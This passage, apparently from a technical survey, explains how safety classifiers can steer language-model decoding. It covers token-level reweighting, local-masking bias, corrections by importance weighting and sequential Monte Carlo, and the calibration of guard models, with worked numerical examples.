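Models trained only to predict text tend to be mediocre classifiers, so Krause and colleagues mix two losses, with a weight of 0.6 on predicting the next token and 0.4 on classifying the whole text. They also divide the log-probabilities by the length of the text, which makes the method more robust but weakens late evidence. At the tenth token, with their learned scale factor at 1, this shrinks the example's fourfold ratio to about 1.15, so the score is 0.47 instead of 0.2. The scale factor and an exponent above 1 can restore some of the difference.

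Liu and colleagues train separate models on toxic and non-toxic comments, using the ordinary next-token loss. Their data are about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators marked as toxic and 1.4 million that none did. The ratio of the non-toxic model's probability P⁺ to the toxic model's P⁻ isn't a prefix score, but Bayes' rule connects the two. If both models are exact, and V′ is the prefix score before the token,

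P⁺ ÷ P⁻ = [V ÷ (1 − V)] ÷ [V′ ÷ (1 − V′)]

The second bracket is the same for every candidate, so rescaling removes it. The method therefore multiplies by the odds of safety, V ÷ (1 − V), whereas the soft product multiplies by V. If two tokens score 0.99 and 0.999, the soft product raises the safer token's probability relative to the other's by less than 1%, while the odds raise it about tenfold. With the exponent of 2 that Liu and colleagues use for toxicity, the increase is about a hundredfold. The method can thus reverse the generator's ranking of two tokens that are both very safe.

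Limited access to the generator is less of an obstacle. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3 through an interface that returned log-probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

*DIRECTOR* (Arora et al., 2022) builds the classifier into the generator. A normal generator ends in a layer that turns its internal state into one logit for each possible next token. *DIRECTOR* adds a second layer of the same size, which outputs a safety score for each of those tokens in the same pass. Training alternates between ordinary text and labelled text, including toxic Wikipedia comments. The total loss is the next-token loss plus a multiple of the classification loss. The labels can apply to whole texts or single tokens.

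Each training text has only one next token at each position, so only that token's score gets a label. An optional extra loss pulls the other scores towards 0.5. The main drawback is that developers need the generator's weights and have to retrain it. When Arora and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the classifier, the replies were safe much less often.

Troshin and colleagues get similar speed with an external model. Their version of Deng and Raffel's method computes one baseline score for the text so far, then uses each token's stored vector to compute a correction for that token. It needs only one pass, regardless of the number of candidates. It performed about as well as Deng and Raffel's slower model on toxicity and sentiment. Training it to match the slower model's scores worked slightly better than training it on the original labels, perhaps because the slower model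 had already averaged the conflicting labels on short fragments.

A one-pass model is faster, but the scores it can represent are mathematically limited. If the scores are arranged in a table with a row for every possible prefix and a column for every token, the model can fill it only with combinations of a limited number of patterns, at most the length of its internal vector. Toxicity data needed fewer patterns than that. However, Troshin and colleagues show that a rule about which first names may go with which surnames can need as many patterns as there are names. Safety rules about dangerous combinations of harmless ingredients look more like this name rule than like toxicity, so the toxicity result may not apply to them.

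Mudgal and colleagues' method, controlled decoding, uses a scorer that needs a pass for each candidate. Because the current score equals the weighted average of the next ones, such a scorer can be trained at each prefix to match its own average for the next step, and only the finished answer needs a label. Troshin and colleagues report that the developers of value-augmented sampling, a related method, compared both designs on language tasks and found the per-candidate one more accurate.

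### Hidden states and running costs

As a generator computes the next token, each layer produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a very small classifier that takes those numbers as input. Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum, on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion.

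This means probes add almost no computation when used for monitoring, but multiplying by their scores requires extra passes of the generator. *PGuard* (2026) describes a monitor of this type, which uses the state at a given position to score the text up to and including the current token, while the same pass predicts the next one. To score a candidate for the next token, the program must therefore first run the generator on that candidate. Scoring 20 candidates would take 20 passes, although the program could run them in parallel. A developer could instead train a second output layer, as Arora and colleagues do, to predict all the scores before running the generator on any candidate.

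The table gives the requirements of each method. The passes are those needed in addition to the generator's normal work.

| Method | Extra passes per token | Same tokenizer needed? | Access to the generator | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | One per candidate, up to 200 | Yes | Output probabilities | 1.988 s per reply with 10 candidates, against 0.228 s unguided |
| GeDi | Two, in parallel | Yes | Output probabilities | 0.095 s per token, against 0.060 s unguided |
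| DExperts | Two | Yes | Output probabilities; the top 100 are enough | Two smaller models run beside the generator |
| DIRECTOR | None | Built in | Weights, with retraining | 0.316 s per reply, against 0.228 s unguided |
| Reward-augmented decoding | One per candidate | Yes | Top-k logits | Grows with the number of candidates |
| Its low-rank successor | One | Yes | Top-k logits | Nearly constant |
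| Linear probe | None for the current text; one generator pass per candidate | Built in | Hidden states | 377,000 operations per score |

Troshin and colleagues count one pass for GeDi, but Krause and colleagues describe two. The timings for FUDGE and DIRECTOR come from Arora and colleagues, who used a chatbot with 400 million parameters. These timings are per reply, so they also depend on reply length. Krause and colleagues measured 3.116 seconds per token for Dathathri and colleagues' method.

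Arora and colleagues also timed a simpler method, in which a classifier picks the best of several finished replies. It took 0.247 seconds per reply, only 8% longer than generating without guidance, and its replies were safe more often than FUDGE's. The time spent scoring each token is therefore hard to justify unless the language model and classifier share a pass.

### Streaming guards as a source of scores

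Since 2025, several groups have released guard models that score an answer while the generator writes it. Most are designed to stop generation, and their outputs need some interpretation before anyone multiplies the generator's probabilities by them.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that outputs the probabilities of "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe" after every token. The developers made its training labels by sampling continuations from each prefix and marking the prefix as a possible boundary if at least 85% of them were unsafe or controversial. They kept the boundary only if a second language model classified the text as already unsafe. The sampling step comes close to measuring a prefix score, but the second step deliberately excludes any prediction of what follows. Lenin and colleagues' model likewise outputs the probability that the text so far is unsafe, and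 its training labels switch from safe to unsafe where the harmful passage begins.

Kavumba and colleagues' model, StreamGuard, is the best match, since it predicts the average harmfulness of likely continuations. One minus its output is defined the same way as a prefix score, except that other models wrote the continuations. It takes text instead of token numbers, so it doesn't need the generator's tokenizer. Each decision takes 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds, fast enough to check each token as it appears. Scoring 200 candidates one after another would take at least 0.48 seconds per token, so the program would have to process them in batches or consider far fewer.

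Two other systems show how unreliable scores on fragments can be. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes both missed attacks and needless blocking of sensitive but harmless text to the lack of future tokens. *SentGuard* (2026) reports that decisions on single tokens are unstable, so it scores whole sentences. A sentence-level score can't guide the choice of the next token, though it could help a program choose among candidate sentences. *NExT-Guard* (2026) avoids token labels by tracking internal features that differ between safe and unsafe samples. These features may work well as alarms, but the method doesn't turn them into probabilities that the text will end safely.

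### Steering into unfamiliar text

Even a well-trained classifier can fail during decoding, because steering changes which texts it has to score. In the earlier example, the generator picks S one time in ten and the soft product picks it 91.7% of the time. If the training answers come from the unmodified generator, only a tenth of them pass through S. With two such choices in a row, 84% of the guided answers pick S both times, and their scores depend on what the classifier learned from 1% of the training data.

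Collecting prefixes from the guided system and having the unmodified generator complete them is a better remedy than training on the guided system's finished answers. The soft product needs the chance of safety when the unmodified generator writes the rest, and training on the guided system's answers would change what the score means. If the guidance worked perfectly, every answer would end safely, every prefix would score 1, and the next version's scores would not favor any token over another.

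The choice of model for those completions affects how well the guard works. Kavumba and colleagues' guard caught 93.8% of unsafe answers by the end of the sentence where the harm began when they used continuations only from Llama 3 8B, and 85.9% when they used only Qwen2.5 7B. A developer who adopts a ready-made guard should therefore expect its scores to be more accurate for some generators than for others.

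### Counting the same evidence twice

Developers often have several safety classifiers and want to multiply by all of their scores. Yang and Klein multiplied by the scores of three predictors in their poetry experiment, for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence. They assumed the three were conditionally independent, which is reasonable for those properties. Safety classifiers' scores are rarely independent, because the classifiers often share training data and respond to the same words.

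Suppose the generator gives token A a probability of 0.8 and token B a probability of 0.2, and a classifier scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. A developer then adds exact copies of the classifier.

| Number of copies | Product for A | Product for B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.400 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.180 | 69.0% |
| 2 | 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.200 | 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.162 | 55.2% |
| 3 | 0.8 × 0.5³ = 0.100 | 0.2 × 0.9³ = 0.146 | 40.7% |

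Each copy of the classifier adds 1 to the exponent on its score, so three copies make B the more likely token even though they contain no new evidence. Real classifiers overlap only partly, so the effective exponent is between 1 and the number of classifiers, and it varies from text to text.

Another problem is that multiplying scores from classifiers for different harms can give a result that is too strict or too lenient. Suppose one classifier gives a 0.5 chance that an answer will contain no violence, and another gives a 0.5 chance that it will contain no encouragement of self-harm. Multiplying gives a 0.25 chance that it will contain neither. If the same continuations are bad in both ways, the true figure is 0.5, so the product is too strict. If half the continuations are violent and the other half encourage self-harm, the true figure is 0, so the product is too lenient. The possible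 error is smaller when both scores are high. With two scores of 0.9, the product is 0.81 and the true figure is between 0.8 and 0.9.

Cunningham and colleagues combine classifiers by averaging their logits, giving their probe a weight of 0.55 and a separate language model 0.45. Averaging a classifier with an exact copy of itself leaves its score unchanged, but the rule is too cautious when the evidence is independent. If the odds start out even and two independent classifiers each put them at 9 to 1 for safety, the combined odds should be 81 to 1, but the average stays at 9 to 1. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests on attempted attacks, the probe's scores were less correlated with the separate model's than two separate models' scores were with each other, and combining a separate model with the probe also worked better than combining it with another separate model. A developer can avoid the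 independence assumption by training one classifier on a single label for overall safety, but then has to retrain it whenever the definition of safety changes.

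## Decoding token by token and correcting the bias over whole answers

Once a program can get a prefix score for each candidate token, it can apply the soft product in a loop:

1. Run the generator on the prompt and the text so far, and read its probability for every token.
2. Drop the implausible tokens, for instance by keeping only the 200 most likely.
3. Attach each remaining token to the text and compute the prefix score of the result.
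4. Multiply each token's probability by its score, raised to an exponent if the developer has chosen one.
5. Add up the products to get the normaliser, and divide each product by it.
6. Draw a token from the resulting distribution and append it. Go back to step 1 unless that token ends the answer.

A hard veto differs only in step 4, where every score becomes 1 or 0.

The loop rescales at every token, so it samples from the local product. The global product multiplies the generator's probability for a whole answer by the classifier's score for that answer, and rescales once over all possible answers. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, explain that the two usually differ because most practical scores reflect only the text so far and one more token. The loop can then choose an opening that scores well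 but rarely leads to a high-scoring answer. As derived earlier, the loop samples exactly from the global product if each prefix score equals the average score of the finished answers that the generator would write from that prefix.

### A two-token example

Suppose a generator writes two-token answers, starting 90% of them with token *a* and 10% with token *b*. Only 1% of the answers that start with *a* end safely, compared with 99% of those that start with *b*. These are the same numbers as for U and S, but the classifier now detects unsafe answers only at the second token. It scores both first tokens at 1, and a hard veto removes the unsafe endings.

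| Answer | Generator | Local masking | Global product |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, safe ending | 0.9% | 90% | 8.3% |
| a, unsafe ending | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| b, safe ending | 9.9% | 10% | 91.7% |
| b, unsafe ending | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

Local masking, which applies the veto token by token, doesn't affect the first choice, so 90% of answers still open with *a*. After *a*, it removes endings that held 99% of the probability, and rescaling raises the safe ending from 1% to 100%. Every answer now passes the check. But in the global product, only 8.3% of answers (0.009/0.108) open with *a*, so local masking makes these answers almost eleven times as common as they should be.

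The normalisers contain the missing information. At the second token, the products add up to 0.01 after a and 0.99 after b. The loop divides by these sums and then discards them, so it treats an opening with almost no good continuations the same as one with many. Multiplying each opening's probability by its discarded normaliser gives 0.009 for a and 0.099 for b, which are in the same proportion as in the global product.

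Even a classifier that can tell whether a safe ending still exists doesn't remove the bias. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows this with strings of three binary digits, all equally likely, under the rule that exactly one digit must be 1. The valid strings are 001, 010 and 100, and each should appear a third of the time. Local masking allows either digit first, so half of its strings start with 1 and have to be 100, while 001 and 010 get a quarter each. The mask correctly allows both first digits, but it doesn't account for 0 leading to twice as many valid strings as 1.

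### What forced endings do to an answer

An ending that the generator would write once in a hundred attempts is often strange. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) gives the example of a rule that no word may be longer than five characters. A generator can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then it has no sensible way to continue. A safety veto can cause the same problem in an answer that has begun to comply with a dangerous request. Once the veto blocks each useful next word, the only continuations left are ones to which the generator assigns low probability.

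The classifier is also less reliable on forced endings, because they are rare in its training answers, which come from the unmodified generator. Its mistakes also matter more on these endings. Suppose it wrongly passes 1% of unsafe endings, weighted by probability. After b, these errors hardly matter because almost all endings are safe. After a, safe endings have a total probability of 1% and wrongly passed ones 0.99%, so about half of what gets through is unsafe.

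Local masking opens with "a" 90% of the time, so 45% of its answers would be unsafe. With the same faulty classifier, 7.6% would be unsafe under either the global product or an output filter that retries until a draft passes. A token-by-token veto can therefore produce a much larger share of unsafe answers than the same classifier applied to finished answers, even though all its answers have passed the same final check.

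### Weighting finished answers

Importance weighting is a standard statistical remedy for sampling from the wrong distribution. The program draws several whole answers from the local product and gives each a weight, which is the ratio between the answer's score under the target distribution and its probability under the local product. It then picks one answer with a probability proportional to its weight. If Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the normalisers at successive tokens, and V₁, V₂ and so on are the prefix scores of the text after each token, the weight works out as

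Z₁ × (Z₂ ÷ V₁) × (Z₃ ÷ V₂) × … × (Zₙ ÷ Vₙ₋₁)

With a hard veto, every surviving text has a score of 1, so the weight is the product of the normalisers. With exact scores, each normaliser equals the previous prefix score, so every answer gets the same weight and no correction is needed. The decoding loop has already computed these numbers, so the weights take almost no extra computation.

If a program drafts ten answers in the example, on average nine open with a, each with a weight of 0.01, and one opens with b, with a weight of 0.99. From such a set it picks the b-answer 91.7% of the time (0.99/1.08). But 35% of the time all ten drafts open with a, so the program has to return an a-answer. Averaged over all possible draws, it returns an a-answer 39% of the time with ten drafts and 10.5% with fifty, compared with 90% for the uncorrected loop and 8.3% for the global product. Loula and colleagues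 note that the number of drafts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the distribution that supplies the drafts.

The average weight is an unbiased estimate of the global normaliser, so a program can use it to decide when to abstain, just as it can use the normaliser at a single token. But when all ten drafts start with *a*, the average is only 0.01, while the true normaliser is 0.108.

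### Sequential Monte Carlo

Importance weighting wastes effort, because the program finishes every answer before comparing any of them. Sequential Monte Carlo compares them along the way. It keeps a fixed number of partial answers, called particles, and repeats three steps:

1. Extend each partial answer by a token drawn from the local product.
2. Multiply its weight by the new normaliser, divided by the previous prefix score.
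3. Resample, which means drawing a new set of partial answers from the current ones, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights. The new set starts with equal weights.

Partial answers with high weights are likely to be copied several times, and those with low weights tend to disappear. The copies then continue with different tokens. If a long answer followed the second token, sequential Monte Carlo would drop most of the a-texts at that token, before generating the rest of them.

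Loula and colleagues resample only when a few partial answers hold most of the weight, because resampling at every token would needlessly reduce variety. They measure how concentrated the weight is with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Nine partial answers with a weight of 0.01 each and one with 0.99 have an effective sample size of about 1.2. The program resamples when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, such as a third of the number of partial answers.

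Sequential Monte Carlo can also use classifiers that are too slow to score every candidate token. The sampler draws from a local product based on a fast check, runs the slow classifier once on each extended text, and multiplies that text's weight by the ratio of the new score to the old one. Each step can add more than one token. In their Python experiment, Loula and colleagues extended each program by a full line before reweighting it. A safety classifier that works only on whole sentences could be used in the same way, although it couldn't guide the choice of individual tokens.

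They tested the method on four tasks, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and ten partial answers. The unmodified generator's SQL database queries returned the right result 53.1% of the time, and local masking of invalid syntax raised this to 55.9%. Importance weights raised it to 59.7%, and sequential Monte Carlo with an extra check on column names raised it to 62.0%. In another task, the generator wrote a formal goal for a planning problem. Local masking scored 8.6% and importance weights scored 8.3%. The full method scored 41.9%, largely because it used a slow check that simulated the plan.

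Weight corrections alone brought modest gains, and Loula and colleagues suggest that local masking may distort code and formal languages less than it distorts ordinary prose. Resampling mattered more for efficiency. With it, sequential Monte Carlo matched or beat importance weighting on three of the four tasks while using a tenth as many partial answers. The slow checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

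### Learned scores as twist functions

Zhao and colleagues combined sequential Monte Carlo with learned prefix scores in 2024. They call these scores twist functions because they bend the generator's distribution towards texts that will score well when finished. Drawing each token from the soft product makes the weights at that step vary as little as possible. At the last token, the method uses the real classifier's score for the finished answer, so it targets the correct global product however poor the earlier scores were.

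Suppose the classifier in the two-token example only weakly detects the danger and scores the openings at 0.5 for a and 0.9 for b. The soft product still opens with a 83.3% of the time. At the second token, the normalisers are 0.01 and 0.99 as before, and dividing them by the earlier scores gives weights of 0.02 and 1.1. Multiplying these weights by the shares of the two openings, 0.833 and 0.167, and rescaling returns a to 8.3%. With enough partial answers, a badly calibrated prefix score therefore adds computation without changing the final distribution, whereas it would change the final distribution of an uncorrected loop.

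Their main safety experiment sought out toxic stories rather than filtering them out, which is useful for finding rare failures. The stories came from a model with 33 million parameters that normally writes for children. A story counted if a classifier rated it more than 99% likely to be toxic, and finding one by plain retrying could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Importance weighting with drafts from the unmodified generator generally found none. Sequential Monte Carlo with learned scores succeeded with enough partial answers, and drawing tokens from the soft product reduced the number needed by orders of magnitude. With those draws, resampling made no visible difference because the learned scores had already guided the choice of tokens.

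How the scores were trained also mattered. In a version of the task that multiplied by the toxicity probability itself, Zhao and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each soft product and the target. It was 3.24 with scores trained by Yang and Klein's method and 1.11 with Zhao and colleagues' contrastive training, which raises the scores of prefixes taken from good samples of the target and lowers those of prefixes that the current scores already favor. The gap was smaller when the target was one-star product reviews, with divergences of 1.01 and 0.55.

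Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, made the story task harder by raising the toxicity probability to the power of 10. Plain rejection sampling then accepted 0.06% of drafts, compared with 0.99% at an exponent of 1. Contrastive training struggles when good samples are this rare, so Kim, Nam and Lee trained the generator on the output of sequential Monte Carlo, learned new scores for the retrained generator, and repeated the cycle. They adjusted the weights to keep the target tied to the original generator.

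The KL divergence fell from 7.97 to 7.03 after one round, but only to 7.02 after a second. The method also requires retraining the generator, which using a safety classifier was meant to avoid. Kim and colleagues warn that poor scores can quickly concentrate the weight on a few partial answers, leaving few candidates to choose from.

All of these methods need more computation when the target text is rare. Safe answers to ordinary prompts are common, so the correction needs few partial answers. Safe answers may be rare when a prompt is designed to extract harmful text, which is also when protection matters most.

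### Sampling without scoring the whole vocabulary

Computing a normaliser exactly requires a score for every candidate token. Lipkin and colleagues' method, adaptive weighted rejection sampling, needs only a few checks. It draws a token from the generator and checks it. If the token fails, the method removes it and draws again from the rest. The first token to pass has exactly the distribution that full masking would give.

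Removing rejected tokens solves a problem with Einbinder and colleagues' threshold, where the program could draw U ten times in a row and never find S. After one rejection, U is gone, so the next draw has to be S. In general, there can't be more rejections than tokens that fail the check, however unlikely the acceptable ones are.

The program still needs an estimate of the normaliser for the weights. To get one, it goes on drawing after the first accepted token, without restoring the rejected ones, until a second draw passes. The accepted token stays available, so it can come up again. The estimate is

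(1 − R) ÷ (n + 1)

where R is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first acceptance, and n is the number rejected in both rounds. In the example, suppose the text has opened with a and there is one safe ending, with a probability of 0.01, and one unsafe ending.

| What happens | How often | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the unsafe ending, then accepts the safe one twice | 99% | 0.01 ÷ 2 = 0.005 |
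| Accepts the safe ending, rejects the unsafe one, accepts the safe one again | 0.99% | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 |
| Accepts the safe ending twice | 0.01% | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |

The average is 0.00495 + 0.00495 + 0.0001 = 0.01, which equals the true normaliser. A single estimate can be far off, but sequential Monte Carlo needs only independent estimates that are right on average.

In a pattern-matching task, Lipkin and colleagues found that adaptive rejection usually checked only two or three tokens per step. Local masking took 0.13 seconds per text with adaptive rejection and 6.91 seconds when it checked the whole vocabulary, with about the same accuracy. They then used adaptive rejection inside sequential Monte Carlo with five partial answers and compared it with an output filter that wrote ten complete drafts and discarded the invalid ones. The scores below are accuracies, except for molecules, which are scored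 from 0 to 1 on how drug-like they are.

| Task | Generator alone | Local masking | Output filter | Sequential Monte Carlo | Seconds, filter and Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries | 0.530 | 0.569 | 0.600 | 0.608 | 2.76 and 5.33 |
| JSON documents | 0.683 | 0.781 | 0.845 | 0.903 | 6.24 and 10.51 |
| Planning goals | 0.032 | 0.180 | 0.205 | 0.528 | 4.55 and 2.62 |
| Molecules | 0.150 | 0.568 | 0.539 | 0.568 | 1.96 and 1.52 |
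| Pattern matching | 0.570 | 0.993 | 0.781 | 0.990 | 0.28 and 0.36 |

The output filter did about as well on SQL in half the time, and it beat local masking on SQL and JSON. It fell far behind on planning goals, where the generator rarely succeeded unaided and often none of its ten drafts was usable. Local masking needed no correction for molecules and pattern matching. Lipkin and colleagues attribute this to checks that allow a prefix only if some valid continuation exists, so the loop never reaches a dead end. But texts in those tasks are scored separately, so a biased mixture of valid texts can still score well.

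The method assumes a check that passes or fails each token. For a soft product, a program can use the simpler version, which doesn't remove rejected tokens. It draws a token from the generator, accepts it with a probability equal to its prefix score, and otherwise draws again. For U and S, this again takes about nine draws on average. Rejected tokens must stay available because a token with a score of 0.5 can fail once by chance. To get this version's unbiased estimate of the normaliser, the program keeps drawing after the first acceptance until a second token passes, then divides 1 by one more than the total number of rejections.

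### Looking further ahead

Better first guesses reduce the number of partial answers needed. Dang and colleagues (June 2026) study rules that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a text one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. Their first method masks every token after which the text can't be validly completed within the remaining token budget. Ordinary local masking doesn't look ahead in this way, so a model writing a program can keep opening brackets and run out of tokens before closing them.

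Their second method also estimates how likely a valid ending is. It trains a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text, to imitate the generator. A program can then compute the exact probability, under the simpler model, that a text will end up obeying the rule. This probability is a kind of prefix score for formal rules, and the program uses it to choose tokens and, in some experiments, to weight partial answers.

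One test had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters write function calls in JSON. With ordinary local masking, 95.3% of the outputs followed the required format using four partial answers, and only 95.4% using sixteen. Both new methods reached 100%. The first made generation 10% slower than with no constraint, and the second made it 3 to 10 times slower, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model.

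The probability estimates helped only when combined with resampling. On SQL queries, accuracy with a single partial answer was 59.8% for local masking and 56.2% for the hidden Markov model. With four partial answers, it was 65.4% for local masking and 67.9% for the hidden Markov model. Dang and colleagues explain that resampling can't correct a single partial answer, so any errors from the hidden Markov model remain. A finite automaton can enforce a list of banned phrases, but developers still need a learned classifier to judge whether an explanation would help someone make a weapon.

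### Text-diffusion models

Text-diffusion models start with a row of blanks and fill in some of them at each step, in any position. In *Twist, Don't Tilt* (September 2026), Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues proved that the same kind of bias arises across these steps, even when each step samples perfectly from the model's current predictions for valid texts, because the predictions for the remaining blanks change once the model has filled in the first ones. In their three-token example, a decoder picks one option a third of the time, based on an estimated 50% chance of a valid ending. After that choice, the model revises the estimate to 90%, which makes the correct share 9/19, or 47%. They correct for this by using the ratio of the new estimate to the old one as a weight in sequential Monte Carlo. The bias disappears if the product of these ratios is the same for every valid sequence of steps,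 for example when the model fills in all the blanks at once.

### From exact checks to a fallible safety score

Most of these experiments concern code, SQL and grammar, where a program can check the rule reliably. The mathematics works for any non-negative score, including a safety classifier's. But the corrections only bring the system closer to the generator's distribution multiplied by the classifier's final score. They can compensate for poor prefix scores, but not for a wrong final score.

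Suppose nine drafts are unsafe and correctly score 0.01, while a tenth is just as unsafe but wrongly scores 0.99. Sampling a draft in proportion to its score selects the tenth 91.7% of the time, and returning the highest-scoring draft selects it every time. Generating more drafts doesn't help, because a larger set is more likely to contain an unsafe draft that the classifier wrongly scores as safe.

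Weights also can't recover text that the program never generated. If a hard veto wrongly rejects an opening, or top-k truncation removes it, every answer with that opening is lost. Loula and colleagues assume that a prefix with a score of zero has no acceptable continuation. A parser can guarantee this, but a thresholded safety score can't, because an answer that starts by quoting a threat may go on to explain how to report it. It is therefore better to use soft scores during generation and apply any hard veto only to the finished answer.

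*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo and Small Language Models* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test closer to ordinary conversation, in which a Llama model with 8 billion parameters replied in a dialogue while using between one and six specified grammatical constructions. An earlier system, which multiplied token probabilities by FUDGE scores and wrote a single reply, included 69.1% of the specified constructions. Sequential Monte Carlo drew tokens from the unmodified generator and weighted the partial replies with short Python programs. It included 49.2% with one partial reply, 71.6% with eight and 78.1% with 32, while the rated quality of the replies hardly changed.

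The two systems also used different scores, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the decoding method. It does show that a program can steer a conversation without scoring every candidate token. With a safety classifier, the program would need one score per partial answer at each step, which takes much less computation than scoring 200 candidates.

Keeping many partial answers slows decoding. In a related experiment, McCurdy and colleagues found that the same model wrote only 60 words per minute with 32 partial answers, below the 70 to 90 at which second-language learners read. The program also can't show any text until all the surviving partial answers agree on it, so the user has to wait, as with an output filter. The plain loop can display each token immediately, but it can't revise an opening, so its safety depends on accurate prefix scores from the first few words.

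## Calibrating the classifier and setting the exponent or threshold

A classifier's prefix scores can rank a dangerous token above a harmless one, or rank the tokens correctly but give them the wrong probabilities. Developers can often correct wrong probabilities after training, and these errors harm some combination rules far more than others.

A safety classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are safe. If it scores prefixes, about 80% of the answers that the unmodified generator writes from prefixes scored at 0.8 should be safe. A reliability curve shows how well calibrated a classifier is. To draw one, the developer sorts texts into bins by score and plots the share of safe texts in each bin against the bin's average score. A calibrated classifier's curve follows the diagonal. An overconfident classifier's curve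 is too flat. For example, perhaps only 90% of the texts it scores at 0.99 are safe, while 10% of the texts it scores at 0.01 are safe.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the curve to one number. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the usual definition:

ECE = sum over all bins of (texts in the bin ÷ all texts) × |accuracy − average confidence|

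Confidence is the probability the classifier gives its predicted label, so a safety score of 0.01 counts as 99% confidence in "unsafe". Suppose a classifier is 95% confident about 80 texts and labels 68 of them correctly, and is 65% confident about another 20 and labels 13 correctly. It is overconfident by 10 points on the 80 texts, and its confidence matches its accuracy on the 20, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.08.

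A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. If 86% of a generator's answers are safe, a classifier that scores every text at 0.86 has an ECE of zero, but multiplying by its scores has no effect on the generator's output. The Brier score and log loss compare each score with its own outcome. The Brier score averages the squared differences. Log loss averages the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label, so it penalises confident mistakes most. Log loss is particularly relevant to soft products because they also depend on the logarithm of the score.

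### Why products need better calibration than thresholds

A threshold uses only the order of the scores. If a developer applies the same strictly increasing function to every score and to the cutoff, the same tokens pass. The soft product uses the ratios between scores, and only multiplying every score by the same constant preserves them all.

Temperature scaling, the standard fix for overconfidence, divides the classifier's logits by a constant T, which the developer chooses to minimise log loss on held-out examples. This preserves the order of the scores but changes their ratios. With T = 2, U's score rises from 0.01 to 0.09 and S's falls from 0.99 to 0.91, so U's share under the soft product increases from 8.3% to 47.5%. A threshold of 0.5 still removes U, but the developer would have to raise a threshold of 0.10 to 0.25 to keep the same decisions as before.

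If the classifier was overconfident, 47.5% is the correct share, and the original scores suppressed U too much. An exponent can replace the temperature when scores are well below 0.5, because dividing the logits by T is then almost the same as raising the score to the power 1/T.

Scores can also be wrong because unsafe texts were more common in the tuning data than they are in use. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a benchmark where half the texts are unsafe, but only 1% of real traffic is. If safe and unsafe texts otherwise look the same as before, each text's odds of being safe are 99 times higher than its score implies. A score of 0.01 should become 0.50, and 0.99 should become 0.9999. With the corrected scores, the soft product gives U 81.8%. The correction adds the same constant to every score's logit, so it preserves the order of the scores, and a re-tuned threshold makes the same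 decisions.

Errors that affect only some tokens are harder to repair. If the classifier scores U at 0.20 instead of 0.01, U's share under the soft product rises to 64.5%, while a threshold of 0.5 still removes it. Suppose instead that the generator gives a harmless word a probability of 0.95 and an alternative 0.05. The classifier wrongly scores the harmless word at 0.02 and correctly scores the alternative at 0.95. The soft product then cuts the harmless word's probability to 28.6%, and the threshold removes the word entirely.

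| Rule | U's share, score correct (0.01) | U's share, score wrong (0.20) | Harmless word, score correct (0.95) | Harmless word, score wrong (0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft product | 8.3% | 64.5% | 95% | 28.6% |
| Exponent of 2 | 0.09% | 26.9% | 95% | 0.8% |
| Exponential tilt, λ = 2 | 55.9% | 65.0% | 95% | 74.7% |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 95% | 0% |

In both cases the tilt changes less than the soft product does, with or without the exponent, but it protects least when the scores are correct. A larger exponent keeps U rarer despite the error, but it also reduces the harmless word's probability to almost zero.

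Where an error falls in the score range matters as much as its size. Raising U's score by 0.19 took its share from 8.3% to 64.5%. Lowering S's score by the same amount, from 0.99 to 0.80, takes U's share only to 10.1%, though both errors could add the same amount to ECE. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of classifiers that detect malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, cites a warning that a low ECE doesn't limit the resulting risk, because ECE ignores where in the range the errors lie.

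Like a token threshold, an output filter tolerates errors in the scale of the classifier's scores. It has fewer chances to make a mistake than a token threshold does, because it tests each answer once instead of at every token. If each token of a safe 300-token answer had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly scoring below the threshold, the token threshold would interfere with 26% of such answers. If the scores are calibrated, a developer can also calculate the filter's cutoff. For example, if releasing an unsafe answer is nine times as bad as blocking a safe one, the filter should release only answers that score above 0.9.

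### How well calibrated guard models are

Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found them generally overconfident. Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for classifying prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for classifying answers (MD-Judge).

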